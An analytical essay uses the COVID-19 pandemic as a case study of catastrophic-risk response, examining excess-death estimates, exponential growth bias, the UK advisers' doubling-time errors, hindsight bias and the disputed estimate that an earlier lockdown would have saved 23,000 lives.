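# What the COVID-19 response reveals about society's capacity to handle catastrophic risks

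## What happened in the pandemic, and what can one case show about other catastrophes?

The coronavirus SARS-CoV-2 causes COVID-19, a respiratory disease that doctors first identified in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. The pandemic killed around 20 million people between 2020 and 2023, according to the leading estimates, and almost every government in the world faced the same emergency within a few months. Catastrophes on that scale are rare, and some that people worry about have never happened, so there is little evidence about how a society would cope with one. COVID-19 is the largest recent case and probably the best documented.

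### From Wuhan to the end of the emergency

China closed off Wuhan on 23 January 2020. A week later the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, declared a public health emergency of international concern, then the highest formal alert in international health law. Large outbreaks followed in South Korea, Iran and northern Italy in February. The WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, and by the end of that month many governments had ordered people to stay at home.

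They did so because of the way infections grow. An epidemic expands when each infected person passes the virus, on average, to more than one other. While that average and the pace of transmission hold steady, infections grow exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in every equal period. The usual measure of speed is the doubling time, the number of days infections take to double. An epidemic that starts with N infections and has a constant doubling time of T days reaches N × 2^(t/T) infections after t days, so a government that waits one doubling time faces an epidemic twice as large.

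Governments had two broad ways to slow this growth: voluntary measures and lockdowns. Voluntary measures are official advice, such as to work from home or avoid crowds. A lockdown here means a legally binding order to stay at home except for listed purposes. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* dates the UK's advisory restrictions to 16 March 2020 and its mandatory lockdown to 23 March, a week later.

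According to the inquiry, the UK was the first country in the world to approve a vaccine and begin giving it to the public, in December 2020. Russia had registered a vaccine in August, before its large trial was complete. Meanwhile, the Alpha variant, which spread more easily than earlier strains, drove up British cases in late 2020 and sent the country back into lockdown. Delta followed in the spring of 2021, and a catastrophic wave in India made the middle of that year the deadliest period of the pandemic. Omicron, which appeared in the winter of 2021, was less severe but spread far more easily. Even in the largely vaccinated UK, more than 30,000 people died with COVID-19 between November 2021 and June 2022. The WHO ended the international emergency on 5 May 2023, though the virus still circulates.

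### How many people died

Governments reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths for 2020 to 2023, but that number depends heavily on testing. According to WHO's *COVID-19 deaths* dashboard, the count covers only confirmed cases. WHO passes on the figures its member states send, and those states differ in how they test and define a COVID-19 death. Some recorded only deaths in hospital.

Most researchers therefore prefer excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected for the period. The measure includes people who died of COVID-19 without being tested, and people who died because hospitals were full or because they stayed away from them. WHO's *World health statistics 2026 a visual summary* (2026) puts the excess for 2020–2023 at 22.1 million, about three times the reported toll. The worst year was 2021, with 10.4 million excess deaths, 17.9% above the expected number of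 deaths. By 2023 the annual excess had fallen to 3.3 million.

The cause of the gap between the two counts changed over time. According to Down To Earth's *COVID-19* (2026), a news account of the WHO's figures, the WHO attributes much of the early gap to indirect deaths from strained health care. It attributes the gap after 2022, when many countries stopped widespread testing, to under-reporting. The share of indirect deaths matters to the debate over lockdowns because critics hold that the restrictions themselves killed people. In *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) leaned towards the virus as the main cause of excess deaths. Australia, Japan and New Zealand kept infections low throughout 2020 and 2021 and had little excess mortality. If disruption alone killed on a large scale, deaths should have risen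 there too. This evidence is only suggestive, because all three are rich countries with strong health systems.

Excess deaths are always an estimate, even where every death is recorded, because they are measured against a baseline, the number of people who would have died without the virus, which nobody can observe. The choice of baseline can change the estimate a lot. Msemburi and colleagues first estimated 195,000 excess deaths in Germany for 2020–2021. Their flexible trend line followed a dip in the 2019 figures that their own adjustment of earlier years had created, so it predicted too few deaths. With unadjusted data and a straight trend line, the estimate fell to 122,000. One way to address the problem is to try many baselines. *Beyond death counts* (Niewiadomski, Wojtasik and Łyszczarz, 2026) did this for 28 European countries and estimated 1.54 million excess deaths for 2020–2023.

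Missing data are the larger problem. Only 100 of the WHO's 194 member states could supply national monthly death counts for 2020–2021, including only 6 of 47 in the African region. For most of the rest, the WHO team predicted deaths from other variables, such as the rate of positive tests and the national income level. The gaps matter most for India, where the team scaled up figures from 17 of 36 states and territories to estimate 4.74 million excess deaths (range 3.31 to 6.45 million), against an official count of 0.48 million. That estimate makes up nearly a third of the WHO's global total of 14.83 million for the two years. According to *Construction and validation of a covariate-based model for district-level estimation*, the Indian government disputed both the data and the extrapolation.

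Other groups have made their own calculations:

- *The Economist* built a machine-learning model whose global estimate, as reported in Our World in Data's *Excess mortality during the Coronavirus pandemic (COVID-19)*, is two to four times the confirmed toll.
- The Global Burden of Disease Study, in *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, puts deaths from COVID-19 itself at 18.0 million for 2020–2023. Since it leaves out indirect deaths, a lower figure than the WHO's is to be expected, though the methods differ too much for the gap between them to serve as a measure of indirect deaths.
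- The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, the American institute that coordinates that study, had earlier published excess-death estimates well above everyone else's. For Denmark they ran up to ten times higher than those of three rival models, and *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, a comparison from July 2026, treats them as an outlier.

A reader who wants one number can take roughly 20 million, with an error of several million either way.

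### A warning shot, by size

That toll exceeds those of other recent pandemics but is far below those of the worst ones. Msemburi and colleagues estimate that excess mortality was 0.06% of the world's population in 2020 and 0.13% in 2021. The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 killed 0.04% and 0.03%. The 1918 influenza killed about 1%, which would have been 75 million deaths in the 2020 population.

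Researchers who study global catastrophic risk commonly set the threshold for a global catastrophe at the death of 10% of humanity. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) use this threshold, which they admit is arbitrary, in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing for the UN's disaster-reduction office. They estimate that such an event would be at least 100 times larger than COVID-19. On the WHO's newer figure for the pandemic, it would still be closer to 35 times larger.

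COVID-19 therefore fits the definition of a warning shot, which is a harmful event, short of the worst case, that could prompt preparation for something worse. An event can meet this definition even if no preparation follows.

### From one catastrophe to another

To use COVID-19 as evidence about a different catastrophe, we have to separate what would recur from what was specific to this virus. A rough test is to imagine another hazard and ask whether the same things would still have gone wrong or right.

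Many features of the COVID-19 pandemic were specific to the virus and may not recur in another catastrophe. The risk of death rose steeply with age, which shaped arguments about whom to protect and who should bear the burden. People could pass the virus on before they felt ill. Vaccines came within a year partly because the virus has a surface protein that makes a good target. Researchers identified HIV in the early 1980s, but it still had no vaccine when COVID-19 arrived. The speed of the COVID-19 vaccines was partly luck, so it doesn't show that a vaccine for the next pathogen would come as quickly.

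Other features have little to do with virology. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, none of the UK's four governments (the UK, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish) had a strategy for leaving lockdown when they entered it. Ministers blurred the line between advice and law until the police could hardly enforce either. The government never gave its scientific advisers clearly stated objectives. Each of these failures could easily happen in a cyberattack or a food shortage, because they come from how governments work and the incentives officials have. Many findings are partly specific to pandemics and partly general. The inquiry traces Britain's slow start partly to scarce testing, a problem peculiar to new diseases, and partly to a widespread belief that the country was well prepared, a mistake people can make about any kind of catastrophe.

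Stauffer and colleagues started from a UN catalogue of 302 hazards, picked out ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe, and looked for what the ten have in common. The shared features include exponential growth, worldwide reach, the power to overwhelm existing response capacity, and the erosion of trust and cooperation. COVID-19 had all of these to some degree, so the failures that arose from them are the most likely to recur in other catastrophes. However, the list of features is based on a literature review, a survey of experts and two consultations, and for most of the ten hazards, nobody has ever seen the escalation it describes.

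Separating lasting causes from accidental ones requires a record of who knew what and why they acted, and official reviews supply much of it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a statutory inquiry chaired by Baroness Hallett that reports in numbered modules, described the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and requested by the WHO's member states, reported on the international alarm system in 2021. Sweden's Corona Commission, which finished in 2022, assessed the response of a government that had relied mainly on voluntary measures. In the United States, a Republican-led House subcommittee published its final report in December 2024, much of it about the origin of the virus and the conduct of health agencies.

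COVID-19 also provides many cases to compare, because the same virus reached some 200 countries with different institutions. Peru had 97% more deaths than expected over 2020–2021, while Australia and New Zealand had almost no excess deaths. Since some countries did well, at least part of the damage elsewhere must have come from circumstances or choices that could have been different.

Msemburi and colleagues warn against ranking governments by excess deaths, because age structure, population density, customs and the timing of variants also affect the toll. Broad groupings are more reliable. *Lessons learned and lessons missed*, a study of 40 industrialised countries and US states before mass vaccination, produced largely the same groups of countries with small, medium and large losses as other models did, even though estimates of excess deaths in Spain ranged from about 76,000 to about 90,000.

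Comparisons within one state, such as the United Kingdom, remove some of the noise. In the autumn of 2020, Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown. England kept to weak restrictions and locked down on 5 November. Wales received advice to act on 5 October but waited until the 23rd. The same governments can also be compared over time. All four reacted late in March 2020 and late again to Alpha, but they delayed their planned reopening when Delta arrived, which suggests that they had learned something. None of these observations is fully independent, since governments copied one another and the devolved administrations relied on London. Some questions have only one observation, such as whether the world as a whole contained the virus in early 2020.

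The last step is to infer from a smaller emergency how a society would handle a larger one. Failure in the smaller one comes close to showing that the society would fail in the larger one, but success leaves the question mostly open. Suppose, crudely, that a society's capacity to handle emergencies is a number between 0 and 1, and that an observer considers every value equally likely. Handling a moderate emergency takes at least 0.4, and a severe one at least 0.8. Before any test, the chance that the society can handle the severe emergency is 20%. If it copes with the moderate one, the chance rises to one in three (0.2 divided by 0.6). If it fails, the chance drops to zero.

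The argument is only as strong as the claim that COVID-19 was the easier problem. It was easier in several ways, since pandemics were a familiar danger, governments had plans and agencies for them, and the disease killed a small minority of those it infected. But it was harder to contain than SARS, a related coronavirus disease that spread in 2003, because people with SARS were rarely infectious before they fell ill. Society's capacity also varies by task. The scientists who produced vaccines within a year and the ministers who acted late were doing different jobs, so the record of one group is weak evidence about the other. Whether a catastrophe from advanced AI would be harder in the same respects is a separate question.

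The objection with most force, in my absence of a better test than COVID-19 itself, concerns effort.

Governments and the public may try much harder against a threat that kills one person in ten than against one that kills fewer than one in a hundred. If so, a poor performance in 2020 understates how well they could respond to the deadlier threat. But extra effort helps only if it comes in time, and it may come too late because fear tends to rise with visible deaths, which lag behind exponentially growing infections.

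## Why did people and governments underestimate how fast the virus was spreading?

The danger looked small in early 2020 partly because deaths lag behind infections. Another reason is that most people judge exponential growth as if it were roughly linear, and so underestimate it, even with the figures in front of them. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. Britain's official advisers also got the speed of the epidemic wrong, even though they had mathematical models to use instead of intuition.

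### What the experiments found

In 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria reported that people underestimate exponential growth when they continue a series of numbers by intuition. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) proposed a simple model of this bias in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. If the true series is y = e^(bx), people continue it roughly as if it were y = e^(βbx), with β typically below 0.2. If an epidemic doubles every three days, a person with a β of 0.2 expects it to double every 15 days. After 15 days, the real epidemic is 32 times its starting size, while the imagined one has only doubled, which is hard to tell from growth in a straight line.

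The pandemic let researchers test this bias on a real threat. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) ran three online studies in the United States in the second half of March, reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. In one, participants guessed the number of American cases on each of the five days from 17 to 21 March. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did, although they too guessed too high for the early days. Participants therefore missed how quickly cases were rising, even though they did not think cases were few.

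The other two studies tried to correct the error. In one, a short warning that cases kept doubling every three days made people's guesses about recent case numbers less linear. In the other, Lammers and colleagues asked for forecasts and gave everyone the current case count and the three-day doubling time, but had one group work forward in three-day steps to day 15. That group's final forecasts were 173% higher than those of people who went straight to an answer. In both studies, the group that received help also supported social distancing more.

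*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (Jäckle and Ettensperger, 2021) repeated the forecasting study with about 120 German students in November 2020. The researchers expected a weaker bias, because most of the students had just finished school mathematics and had heard about exponential growth in the news for months. The students were told that American infections had gone from 25,000 to 50,000 in three days, and had to estimate the total 15 days later. Continued doubling would give 1.6 million. The bias was about as strong as in the American sample. Forecasting in steps raised the average estimate by 142%. It also raised approval of contact restrictions by about 0.8 points on a ten-point scale, but had no clear effect on approval of mask rules, restaurant closures or part-remote teaching.

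Lammers and colleagues had recruited their American participants through Amazon's crowdwork site. Jäckle and Ettensperger also re-examined these data and suspected that 10–15% of the participants had answered carelessly or at random. Random answers in this task push the estimates up rather than cancelling out, so the direction of the American results is more reliable than their size. Both teams measured support for restrictions straight after the exercise, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

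The wording of the problem matters a great deal. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, gave 459 Swiss university students a scenario about a country with 974 cases. After 30 days, the country would have about a million cases if they grew by 26% a day without countermeasures, or about 13,000 if countermeasures slowed growth to 9% a day. Each student saw one of four wordings, which described growth as either a daily rate or a doubling time (3 days without measures, 8 days with them) and asked for either a number of cases or a length of time. The researchers asked the students not to use calculators.

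| Growth described as | Question asks for | Median answer without measures (correct answer) | Median benefit of measures (correct answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily rate | Cases in 30 days | 15,000 (about 1 million) | 8,600 cases avoided (about 986,000) |
| Doubling time | Cases in 30 days | 256,000 (about 1 million) | 82,000 cases avoided (about 984,000) |
| Daily rate | Days until 1 million cases | 30 days (30) | 60 days gained (50) |
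| Doubling time | Days until 1 million cases | 30 days (30) | 50 days gained (50) |

If growth were linear, with 26% of the initial 974 cases added each day, there would be about 8,600 cases after 30 days. The median answer of 15,000 is much closer to that than to the correct answer of about a million. The correct answers of 30 days may be partly luck, because a month is a natural guess. But the median answer from students who worked with doubling times was also correct for the slower scenario, at 80 days.

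Many of the students knew about the bias but still guessed too low. Among those who had to estimate case numbers, 83% of the group given daily rates thought other participants would guess too low, yet 90% of that group did so themselves. In the group given doubling times, 91% thought others would guess too low, and 67% did so themselves.

Research on exponential growth bias in infectious disease is still limited. In *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a protocol for a systematic review, Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022) had found only about a dozen eligible studies by February 2022 and judged them too varied to pool statistically. Studies have repeatedly found the bias, but how much it changes what people do in an epidemic is much less certain.

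### Five days or three

The participants in these experiments were students and online volunteers, whereas the UK government took its advice from SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which relied on a modelling subgroup called SPI-M-O. In its *Consensus Statement on 2019 Novel Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020) of 2 March, SPI-M-O judged it "highly likely" that the virus was already spreading steadily within the UK, but it was less successful in judging how fast.

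On 10 March SAGE put the UK four to five weeks behind Italy, and two days later Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the public it was perhaps four weeks. The mathematical biologist Kit Yates reconstructed the calculation in *The UK Was Never Four Weeks Behind Italy*. On 14 March the UK reported 10 deaths and Italy 285. Going from 10 to 285 takes 4.8 doublings, which is 29 days if deaths double every six days but about two weeks if they double every three. The UK reported 260 deaths on 28 March, two weeks later.

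SAGE was still using a slow estimate of the virus's spread after the first restrictions began. James Annan collected the dates of its estimates in a letter to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, posted on the blog julesandjames (2023). SAGE's minutes give a doubling time of 5–6 days on 16 March and 5–7 days on 18 March. On 20 March, SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) reported that intensive-care cases were doubling every three to five days. The same day, the chief medical officer told COBR, the government's emergency committee, to expect infections to double every four to five days (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). SAGE adopted an estimate of three to four days, for intensive-care patients, only on 23 March, the day of the lockdown. On 25 March, SPI-M-O (2020) agreed that the doubling time was the epidemiological factor that most affected how severe a worst case with some control measures would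 be, and chose 3.3 days for planning.

Vallance, however, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that SAGE had realised over the weekend of 14–15 March that the epidemic was both larger and spreading faster than it had thought. Annan suspects that Vallance mixed up two weekends. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the advisers had underestimated both the size of the epidemic and its speed. According to the inquiry, it was clear by 13 March that there were several times more cases than earlier estimates had suggested. The minutes suggest that SAGE corrected its estimate of the speed about a week later.

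If infections double every five days and a government thinks an epidemic is a quarter of its true size, the epidemic is ten days further along than the government believes. That gap stays at ten days, but if the government has the doubling time wrong, its forecasts get worse every day.

### What a week's delay costs

The philosopher Jonathan Birch cites later estimates that cumulative infections in England rose from about 13,500 on 2 March to about 1.6 million on 23 March. That is a 119-fold increase in 21 days, which implies a doubling time of about three days. If infections had doubled every five days instead, the total on 23 March would have been about 250,000.

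The same formula gives the cost of waiting, as the factor by which infections multiply before a government acts:

| Doubling time | One week | Two weeks | Three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5.0 | 25 | 128 |
| 5 days | 2.6 | 7.0 | 18 |
| 7 days | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

The columns for two and three weeks matter because SPI-M-O estimated that any new measure would take that long to affect admissions to intensive care. With a five-day doubling time, a government that acts today should expect admissions to grow between 7-fold and 18-fold before its measures show any effect. With a three-day doubling time, the range is 25-fold to 128-fold, and no health service has that much spare capacity.

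These multipliers assume steady growth, but the three-day doubling time is an average over three weeks. Growth had probably slowed by the third week, as people followed the advice of 16 March. That may partly explain why the inquiry estimated that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by about 23,000, or roughly half, rather than by four-fifths.

### The lost month

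The error about the doubling time came in mid-March, so it cannot explain the slow response in February, which Hallett called "a lost month" in her statement on the *Module 2 Report*. She said the warning signs were there once scientists knew that the virus was causing far more serious illness in China than official figures showed, and that it had spread beyond China. In her view, all four UK governments should then have acted faster, but none did. The prime minister did not chair a COBR meeting until 2 March, although the virus had by then spread to Italy, according to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine. In Northern Ireland and Scotland, ministers discussed the virus only under "any other business" until 24 and 25 February, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*.

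Hallett found that all four governments knew of a "reasonable worst case", the pessimistic end of what advisers regard as a serious possibility, in which up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. But as Birch points out, SAGE's version was pessimistic about the final toll but optimistic about how much time was left. A 4 March draft assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others, so cases would double every four to six days. An article in *The Lancet* had already estimated 2.7 at the end of January, and a team at Los Alamos had estimated between 4.7 and 6.6 in February. SAGE also assumed from 25 February that surveillance would detect an epidemic 9 to 11 weeks before its peak. Ministers could therefore accept the whole forecast and still believe they had months to prepare.

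The UK was testing too few people for surveillance to give that much warning. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry blames scarce testing, the general belief that the country was well prepared, and misleading assurances from the Department of Health and Social Care. For February, the assurances seem to be a more important failure than the scarce testing. Scarce testing was a reason for more alarm, since it meant that a low case count proved little, but it made people who believed the system was ready less alarmed.

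### Bias, poor data or a fixed idea

SAGE's claim that Britain was four weeks behind Italy came from correct exponential arithmetic with the wrong doubling time, so exponential growth bias is a poor explanation for its error. Someone who assumed linear growth would have estimated a much longer gap. The bias may have mattered more among ministers and the public. Even a five-day doubling time means an 18-fold rise in three weeks, which ought to have frightened anyone who worked it out. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), a study of the bias in graphs, states that government officials misperceived the growth. That is plausible, but experiments on students and online volunteers cannot establish it.

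Poor data explain more of the underestimate. In a television debate on 13 March, John Edmunds, an epidemiologist on SAGE, faced the argument that British cases were doubling in under three days. He replied that the raw counts were doubling every 2.5 days only because contact tracing had increased, and that the underlying doubling time was about five days. His concern was reasonable, because more contact tracing finds more cases. Death counts depend less on contact tracing, but the UK had reported only ten deaths by then, too few to settle the matter. According to the *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020), SAGE was still asking officials on 23 March to review how to find out the true infection rate. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) defends SAGE's advice as being as robust as the urgency and the limits of the data allowed.

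But SAGE gave a narrow range even though the data were poor, which is a reason to give a wide one. Pearce (2020), in *Trouble in the trough*, compared the advice with the models behind it. Edmunds's group, at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, estimated that each case infected 2.7 others and thought that 3.9 was credible, which would allow a doubling time close to three days. The group at Imperial College London used a lower range, 2.0 to 2.6. Yet SAGE settled on a doubling time of about five days. Pearce argues that policy discussions became anchored to that number because the same people built the models and turned them into advice. He suggests that modellers know how uncertain their results are but tend to play down the uncertainty once they become advisers.

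Yates reports something similar. Some groups in SPI-M-O had calculated shorter doubling times earlier, but the committee never agreed on them, and members told him that certain groups carried more weight than others. His sources are anonymous and Pearce calls his own analysis provisional, so neither account is conclusive. Still, anchoring fits the events of mid-March better than bias or a shortage of tests, because neither of those can explain why SAGE stayed at five days or more when its members already had shorter estimates. This explanation also doesn't require anyone to have known on 13 March that three days was right, only that the advice should have included it as a serious possibility.

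It is less clear how much difference it would have made to know that infections were doubling faster. Birch attributes part of the delay to a separate assumption, that the country could keep up restrictions for at most 13 weeks. On that view, suppressing the virus in spring would only bring it back at full force in autumn, so a partial slowdown looked better however fast infections were doubling. In its report of 16 March, the Imperial group dropped this assumption, considered restrictions that lasted until a vaccine arrived, and concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy, even with a doubling time of more than five days. The slow estimate therefore did not rule out suppression, but it did make it look less urgent. On 18 March, SAGE still thought that the measures already announced, together with school closures, might be enough to make the epidemic shrink.

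## How should decisions be judged once the outcome is known?

SAGE's belief in mid-March that the epidemic took five days or more to double looks careless today, partly because everyone knows what happened next. Psychologists had shown long before the pandemic that knowing the outcome distorts judgement in at least two ways.

### Two errors in looking back

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Students read the account and gave probabilities for four possible endings. Fischhoff told one group nothing about the ending, and told each of four other groups that a different one had happened. Students who weren't told an ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told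 that the British had won gave it 57%. The average for a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among students told that the Gurkhas had won. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have done without knowing the ending, but this reduced the bias very little.

Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known when it was made. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested for it in 1988, in five studies of medical decisions and money gambles. In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants understood that they had all the information the doctor had, yet they rated the doctor's thinking as worse when the patient died. The participants who were asked whether the outcome should count agreed that it should not.

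COVID-19 seems to have distorted memory in a similar way, with political loyalties adding to the distortion. *Historical narratives about the COVID-19 pandemic are motivationally biased* (Sprengholz et al., 2023) reports four studies with 10,776 people in 11 countries. People's memories of their earlier fear of infection, trust and precautions depended on their current views. Those who identified strongly with being vaccinated or unvaccinated tended to misremember more, and in opposite directions. Warning people about such errors did not help. The distorted memories were also correlated with views on whether to punish politicians and scientists, so the bias could affect how a society assigns blame.

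These findings support judging a decision by the evidence, options and stakes at the time. A government can still be at fault for what it failed to find out. Neil Ferguson, who led the COVID-19 modelling team at Imperial College London and sat on SAGE, writes in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) that before 16 March 2020 it was debatable whether the UK had a surveillance system for COVID-19 at all. He says he pressed for systematic surveillance at SAGE in February. Ministers lacked good data in March partly because of an earlier decision, which should itself be judged by what people knew in February.

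Records made at the time are the best protection against both biases. On 21 February, Ferguson emailed Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, arguing that the government should assume sustained transmission was already happening in the UK until surveillance showed otherwise. That email is stronger evidence of his view at the time than any later recollection could be. Records can also preserve embarrassing mistakes. In the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Missing the Revolution with Covid-19*, a scholar who had worked with public health professionals in China admits to misjudging the outbreak in a major American newspaper in late January.

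### When a small risk justifies a large cost

In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, Scott Alexander (2020) argues that the pandemic was very hard to predict, but that this does not excuse the failure to prepare for it. On 20 February 2020, forecasters with excellent track records gave only a 3% chance that there would be 200,000 cases a month later, which is what happened. The American stock market had reached a record high eight days earlier. In Alexander's view, the real failure was to treat "probably not a disaster" as a reason to do nothing, when a 10 or 20% chance of catastrophe would have justified costly measures.

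A decision table shows when this is right. Suppose a government in early March 2020 can impose strict measures now or wait two weeks for better data. One unit of harm is the harm done by two weeks of strict measures, and all the numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Epidemic is already large (10% chance) | Epidemic is small or contained (90% chance) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 1 | 1.9 |
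| Wait two weeks | 30 | 0 | 3.0 |

Acting now is the better choice, even though nine times out of ten it leads to two weeks of unnecessary restrictions. More generally, acting is better when the probability that the epidemic is real is greater than C/(C + L), where C is the loss from acting needlessly and L is the extra loss from waiting if the epidemic is real. With C at 1 and L at 20, the threshold is just under 5%.

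With a probability of 3%, the same table favours waiting, so Alexander's argument depends on the numbers. In Britain, however, 10% was a low estimate by 2 March, when SPI-M-O judged that the virus was very probably already spreading steadily there. Much of the later argument about lockdowns has been about their costs. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024), a paper by the statistician Simon Wood and colleagues, puts the cost of restrictions per year of life saved well above £30,000, the usual limit for a new medicine in the UK, and warns that the economic damage could shorten lives. These claims, if accepted, imply a higher C or a lower L. If L were only four times C, the threshold would be 20%.

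The argument is strongest for cheap measures. Testing more, planning for a lockdown and advising people to work from home cost far less than imposing a lockdown, so a much smaller risk would justify them.

Alexander is less convincing when he lists people who got the pandemic right. He compiled the list in April, when the outcome was known, and people who warn of every outbreak will sometimes be right. He does address this with the example of the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who raised the alarm about Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in February 2020. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had projected that Ebola cases could reach a million within months, but there were only about 30,000. Alexander counts both warnings as sound because she said that each outbreak might become a disaster and that governments should prepare.

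### Would an earlier lockdown have saved 23,000 lives?

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's most disputed judgement depends on a counterfactual, a hypothetical course of events used to measure a decision's effect. According to the inquiry's executive summary, a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week before the actual one, would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000.

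The estimate comes from Ferguson's evidence and from a paper he wrote with his team, *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). The team fitted a model of transmission in care homes and the wider community to data on deaths, hospital patients, tests and antibodies in each of England's seven NHS regions. They then simulated the epidemic with different lockdown dates. In the simulations, starting lockdown a week earlier reduced deaths up to 1 July from 48,600 to 25,600, and starting it a week later raised them to 132,800.

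The 95% interval for deaths under the earlier lockdown runs from 15,900 to 38,400, so locking down earlier could have saved anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives, a reduction in deaths of 21% to 67%. The central estimate also changed as the team revised its work. An earlier version, *The 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (Knock, Whittles and Lees, 2020), estimated that deaths would have fallen from 36,700 to 15,700, a cut of 57%.

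With a three-day doubling time, acting a week earlier should prevent 80% of the deaths. Ferguson's own estimate at the time was about four days, which lowers the figure to 70%. Care homes probably account for much of the remaining gap. They had 28% of the deaths, and Knock and colleagues estimate that infections inside them kept rising after lockdown, because staff and residents cannot avoid close contact. An earlier lockdown would therefore have protected residents less than everyone else. The third row below assumes the extreme case, in which it would not have protected them at all.

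| Calculation | Deaths prevented by acting a week earlier |
|---|---|
| Infections double every 3 days | 80% |
| Infections double every 4 days | 70% |
| Doubling every 4 days, but no fewer deaths in care homes | 51% |
| Knock and colleagues' model | 47% (21% to 67%) |

This is only a rough reconstruction. Fewer infections outside care homes would have meant fewer outbreaks inside them, so the true effect of care homes must be smaller than in the third row. The model also did not reproduce care-home deaths well in some regions. Still, a cut of 70% is only just outside the model's range, so the gap between the two approaches is smaller than it appears from the headline figures.

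The model moved more than just the lockdown to an earlier date, so slower growth after the advice of 16 March does not explain the gap. It would have explained it if the model had moved only the lockdown, because the earlier lockdown would then have replaced a week of slower growth.

In February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, wrote to the inquiry to criticise its executive summary. It said the phrase "modelling has established" overstated how certain the figure was. It also raised a concern about what the figure measured. Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that, in the counterfactual, both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March came a week earlier, although this was not explicit in the paper. The regulator did not question the inquiry's conclusions about timing.

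In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary conceded that "established" was too definitive and pointed out that the full report says "estimated" and "could have". He promised stronger checks on future summaries. But he wrote that the point about voluntary measures "does not change the position", because Baroness Hallett had based her finding on all the evidence before her.

Connah is right that the case for acting earlier does not depend on one model, but his reply on the counterfactual is weak. The estimate of 23,000 lives saved is for a scenario in which the government issued its advice around 9 March and locked down around 16 March. A lockdown on 16 March without the earlier advice would have started from a larger epidemic and saved fewer people, and neither letter gives an estimate of the difference.

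The difference matters for blame because the government knew much less on 9 March than a week later. On 6 March, modellers received a list of 116 cases, all but eight of them in travellers or their contacts. Ferguson calculates that the data available on 11 March missed more than 90% of hospitalised cases, which made the epidemic look about two weeks younger than it was. His team first received systematic hospital figures on 16 March. The lack of a lockdown in early March is therefore easier to defend than the lack of voluntary advice, which would have disrupted life little enough to be justified by a suspicion. ITV News' *Coronavirus deaths 'could have been halved if UK entered lockdown week earlier'* (2020) reports that Ferguson told MPs in June 2020 that an earlier lockdown would have halved the deaths, but that what was known about transmission and fatalities at the time warranted the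 actions taken.

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics who have long criticised the official response, object to the estimate itself. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports their three main arguments: that the model's assumptions about early spread and public behaviour cannot be tested, that it mixes the effects of law and voluntary change, and that it was a scenario exercise, not a peer-reviewed study. The first is true of every counterfactual, including the claim that an earlier lockdown would have made no difference. The second is correct, and the regulator's letter supports it. The third is wrong, since Knock and colleagues published in the peer-reviewed journal *Science Translational Medicine*.

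Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) raise a more technical challenge in a presentation of the same work on COVID-19 statistics. They worked backwards from the dates of deaths to the dates of infection and found that fatal infections in England peaked before the lockdown began. Knock and colleagues' model had allowed transmission to change direction only at a few fixed dates. When Wood's team relaxed this assumption in the earlier version of the model, infections again peaked before the lockdown. But working backwards from deaths makes it hard to date a turning point to within a few days, because the time from infection to death ranges from about 15 to 37 days for the middle two-thirds of cases on their figures.

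Even if Wood and colleagues are right, their result weakens the case for the legal order more than the case for acting early. If voluntary measures had already turned the epidemic around, introducing them a week earlier would still have saved many lives. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry says that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. Ferguson replied "We'll never know" when asked at the inquiry whether voluntary measures would have been enough, according to Simmons, who covered the hearing for *The Spectator*.

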